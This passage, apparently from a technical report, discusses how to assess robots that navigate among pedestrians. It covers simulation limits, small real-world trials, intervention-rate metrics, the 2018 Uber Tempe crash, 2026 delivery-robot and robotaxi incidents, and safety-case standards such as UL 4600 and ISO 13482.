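Simulation and real streets also differ in delay. A simulator that moves in steps pauses while the policy computes, but a real pedestrian keeps walking. On the real robot, a scan can be 0.17 seconds old before processing begins. Detection, tracking, prediction, the uncertainty update and the policy then take up to 0.1 seconds each, and the commands travel from a laptop through a router to the robot. If the total delay is 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking towards it at 1.34 metres per second are 0.7 metres closer together than they were in the policy's observation.

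Lighting can also cause errors that have nothing to do with forecasting people. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove into traffic in Tallinn, Estonia, and collided with a bus. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that nine people were hurt. The robot had entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online incident registry. The bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. Starship, the robot's operator, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. An accurate error bound around every pedestrian would not have prevented this. Counting only pedestrians hit by the robot would also have missed the injuries, since the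 people who fell were inside the bus.

Simulated people are usually upright adults of similar shape. Yao and colleagues represent them as circles with a radius of 0.3 to 0.5 metres. A small child is narrower than that and can change direction faster than an adult. A wheelchair 1.2 metres long extends 0.6 metres in front of and behind its centre, so the user's feet can be outside even the largest circle. The detector may also miss the user if its training data contained few wheelchairs. A blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there, in which case she behaves like the simulated people who ignore it, but a long cane reaches well ahead of her body.

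Some people will test a robot deliberately. A teenager who keeps stepping in front of it is hard to predict, so the error bound on his predicted movement grows and the robot gives him more room, which makes it easier to block. If the robot moves away from him, it may turn towards somebody else. A builder can script such a person in the simulator and measure how long the robot stays stuck and how close it comes to others while getting away.

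The simulated square also contains no walls, kerbs or street furniture. Yao and colleagues' method can handle a fixed obstacle only if the builder represents it as a group of stationary people. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that in March 2026, delivery robots from two companies broke glass panels of bus shelters in Chicago within a few days of each other. The companies said nobody was injured, but a system that tracked people perfectly could still have hurt someone sitting behind the glass.

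### Trials with real robots

Yao and colleagues tested their robot on an outdoor terrace of more than 15 by 20 metres. They present four scenes that they call representative, and the robot drove itself in three of them. In one of those three, a person walks across its route, and the robot slows down, turns to pass behind him and continues. In the other two, it gets through a crowd. The scenes show that a policy trained in simulation can drive a real robot without retraining, but not how often it fails, because the paper gives no number of runs or failure rate. Yao and colleagues name the intervention rate as a measure for larger trials in future.

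Choosing scenes in this way is common. *CoCoNav* also gives no rates for its trial on a four-legged robot. Kahn and colleagues counted collisions for their drone and car, but the obstacles were fixed. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes runs in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall. In the gym, people often blocked the robot's path, and in the mall, a pedestrian appeared from a blind corner during a 109-metre drive. These situations are useful to test, but an assessor cannot calculate rates from a description of one success in each.

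The trials with reported numbers are small. The robot in *Following Is All You Need* (2025) drove once along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor and met more than 40 people without a collision. If these count as 40 independent encounters, the result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 7% per encounter. *HiCrowd*'s robot crossed part of a science museum 20 times during a holiday, often among about ten people. The researchers saw no collisions, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% per crossing.

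In the museum, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor walking with it held a handle with a touch sensor. This was a sensible precaution for visitors who had not agreed to take part. However, people may make room for a supervisor when they would not make room for a robot on its own, so the result cannot be applied directly to an unaccompanied robot.

Once an operator can take over, a low collision rate may reflect the operator's skill. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) therefore reports interventions instead, from trials with a wheeled robot and a robot dog on 16 routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometres. The operator took over when a robot came too close to an obstacle or pedestrian or drifted off the walkable area. There are two measures:

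intervention rate = distance driven by the operator / total distance

normalised intervention rate = number of takeovers / total distance

An operator who took over seven times in 2.8 kilometres and drove 10 metres each time would have driven 2.5% of the distance and taken over 2.5 times per kilometre. Takeovers per kilometre are a better measure of safety, because the share of the distance the operator drives depends partly on how soon they hand back control.

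In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), a pedestrian walked across the robot's path twice on each route. The new policy avoided the pedestrian in 76% of cases, compared with 18% and 29% for two versions of an earlier method. On a 400-metre route, the operator intervened 4 times with the new policy and 19 and 11 times with the other two. If each count covers a single run, even the best policy needed help about every 100 metres.

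Both of these pavement systems learned by imitating demonstrations, so neither trial tests uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning. But their way of counting would suit such a test well. One robot could drive the same routes with and without its uncertainty estimate, in random order, with an operator who does not know which version is running.

Intervention counts still depend on the operator. The same robot looks worse with a nervous operator, who takes over early, than with a distracted one, at least until there is an accident. A written rule for when to take over reduces this difference. The builder can later simulate what the robot would have done without each takeover, to estimate how many takeovers prevented a collision. That estimate again depends on how the simulated pedestrian responds.

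### How Uber's test car lost track of a pedestrian

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, the car's system classified each object, predicted its path from that classification and then planned around it. This was not a reinforcement-learned policy with the uncertainty estimates discussed above, but the case is relevant because the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and still did not drive more cautiously. The table shows the classifications the system recorded.

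| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
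| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. It usually predicted that a newly labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" would stay where it was. If the label lasted long enough, it predicted that the object would follow the lane. Neither prediction allowed for the woman walking across the lanes. The system could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its design also did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

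The car was allowed to brake at up to 7 m/s² and to increase its braking by up to 5 m/s³. At about 45 miles per hour, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It had detected an object about 3.5 seconds before that point, and could have stopped within the limits by braking at any time in between. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late.

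Even then it did not brake at once, because the developers were worried about false alarms and had built in a one-second pause for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Smoothing an uncertainty score over several steps also reduces false alarms but delays the response, though in a milder form. An assessor should convert that delay into metres travelled at the vehicle's full speed.

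The changing labels were a sign that the system could not reliably identify what it had detected, but the design ignored that sign. Adaptive error bounds might not have fixed this, because a tracker that treated the woman as a new object would also have reset her error bound to its small initial value. A builder should keep the position history and the error bound when only the label changes, and make the robot slow down when labels keep changing. The builder can test this in the simulator by giving one pedestrian a new label or identity every half second.

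The NTSB's main criticism was that layers of protection were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. In a later closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The remaining protection was the operator. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact.

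Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that experience gave little protection either. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious pedestrian crash, the true rate of such crashes could still have been one in 17,000 trips. Operators said in interviews that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Their training covered such encounters, but the software was not designed to handle them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, most of them minor.

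Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification, to consider crossings outside a crosswalk and to brake even when braking could only soften an impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Because the developers had already studied that crash, this is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar pedestrian, as is a good result in a simulated crowd used for tuning.

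### Incidents in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

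Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also examining whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the nearby school, children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. If nothing else had changed, a car travelling one mile per hour slower might have stopped just in time. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour is enough to stop completely from about 16.

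An uncertainty estimate for tracked people cannot make the robot cautious about a hidden child, because the child isn't tracked until he or she comes into view. The robot has to slow down based on the location, for instance wherever a parked car could hide a child. A simulator needs such hiding places, and the assessor should score the robot's speed as it approaches them, even in episodes where nobody comes out.

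Injuries to pedestrians near pavement robots have also led to legal claims. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, July 2026) reports that a woman has sued, saying a robot struck her repeatedly, and that a cyclist plans to sue over a collision in New Jersey. These are allegations, and no court findings are available on what the robots did.

Incident counts need a denominator, and the available ones can mislead. After the Chicago crashes, Coco Robotics said its robot's collision was the first with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles of deliveries. At the company's stated top speed of 5 miles per hour, a million miles takes at least 200,000 hours, far more than any research trial. But the statement covers only one kind of structure and doesn't give a rate of collisions with people. One event in a million miles is also compatible with a true rate of almost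 five per million miles. The city's trial of the robots runs until May 2027, and a local alderman quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* questioned whether anyone is accurately tracking its costs and benefits.

Official reports also need careful reading. One of Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA lists a seriously injured pedestrian in Los Angeles in July 2026. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, another car had hit the pedestrian before crossing into the Waymo's lane. It would therefore be wrong to count every report with an injured pedestrian as a robotaxi striking someone. The Tallinn case shows that it would also be wrong to drop every report in which the vehicle touched nobody.

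None of these accounts describes a policy trained with the methods discussed here, so they are not evidence for or against uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning. Builders can use them as a list of situations to reproduce, such as a hidden child, a glass wall and a misleading light.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains the approach. Several other standards and laws are relevant to a robot among pedestrians.

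| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use, including physical contact with people | 2014 edition; second edition in final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that can cause harm although no part has failed | Published in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles and other products without human supervision | Third edition, March 2023 |
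| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Legal safety requirements for machinery | Due to replace the 2006 directive in January 2027 |

ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a delivery robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as awaiting approval, so a builder should check which edition applies on the day of assessment. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia links the draft to both the old EU machinery directive and the new regulation, but does not mark it as harmonised. Until the EU formally recognises a standard as harmonised, following it does not create a legal presumption that a robot complies.

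ISO 21448 addresses the kind of failure that occurred in Tempe, where the car reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. The standard was written for road vehicles, but this kind of failure is just as relevant to robots on pavements. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the older standard for hardware and software faults are insufficient for highly automated vehicles, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to cover what they miss.

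UL 4600 covers foreseeable misuse, abuse and physical attacks, so a safety case under it has to address situations such as a teenager blocking the robot. According to its scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient. A builder who has addressed every item still has to show that the safety argument holds for the particular robot and the place where it operates.

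The argument starts with a claim narrow enough to test, such as that the robot can drive at up to 1 metre per second on six named pavements, in dry daylight, with less than one contact with a person per 1,000 hours. It then lists the ways the claim could fail and names a protection for each. A useful protection against missed detections is a separate stop that uses raw distance readings instead of the learned system's detector. Low speed, low weight and soft surfaces limit the harm from any contact that still happens.

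Trials can then proceed in stages, with limits that the operator fixes in advance.

| Stage | People near the robot | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Closed site | Staff and dummies making planned movements | Stopping distance, delay, share of people missed |
| Public site with an attendant | Passers-by, with someone able to stop the robot at once | Takeovers, near misses, errors in forecasts |
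| Public site with remote supervision | Passers-by | Contacts and near misses over thousands of hours |

Before each stage, the builder should write down the simulator's predictions. Suppose it predicts two near misses an hour and the attendant logs six. It is safer to find out which encounters the simulator gets wrong, correct how it models them and make a new prediction for the next stage than to triple the simulated collision rate, because collisions may not increase in proportion to near misses.

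Error bounds are easier to check on the street than collision rates. The robot makes several forecasts a second for each tracked person and soon observes where that person went, so a single afternoon produces thousands of comparisons. If 90% bounds cover only 75% of positions outside a school at closing time, the operator can keep the robot away at that hour before anyone gets hurt. Forecasts for the same person are not independent, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of people than on the number of forecasts. The comparisons leave out people the robot never tracked, and finding them requires a second sensor or someone to review the video.

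Monitoring has to continue after the trials because both the software and the streets change. Evidence from earlier versions only partly applies to an updated system, so the operator should rerun the simulated tests and known failure cases for each update, then install it on a few robots before the whole fleet. The safety case should also state in advance which events will take robots off a route, so that nobody has to decide this under commercial pressure after an injury.

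A software fix also needs evidence that it works. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over school bus safety violations. Waymo had already issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars drove past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so monitoring only for collisions would have missed the problem.
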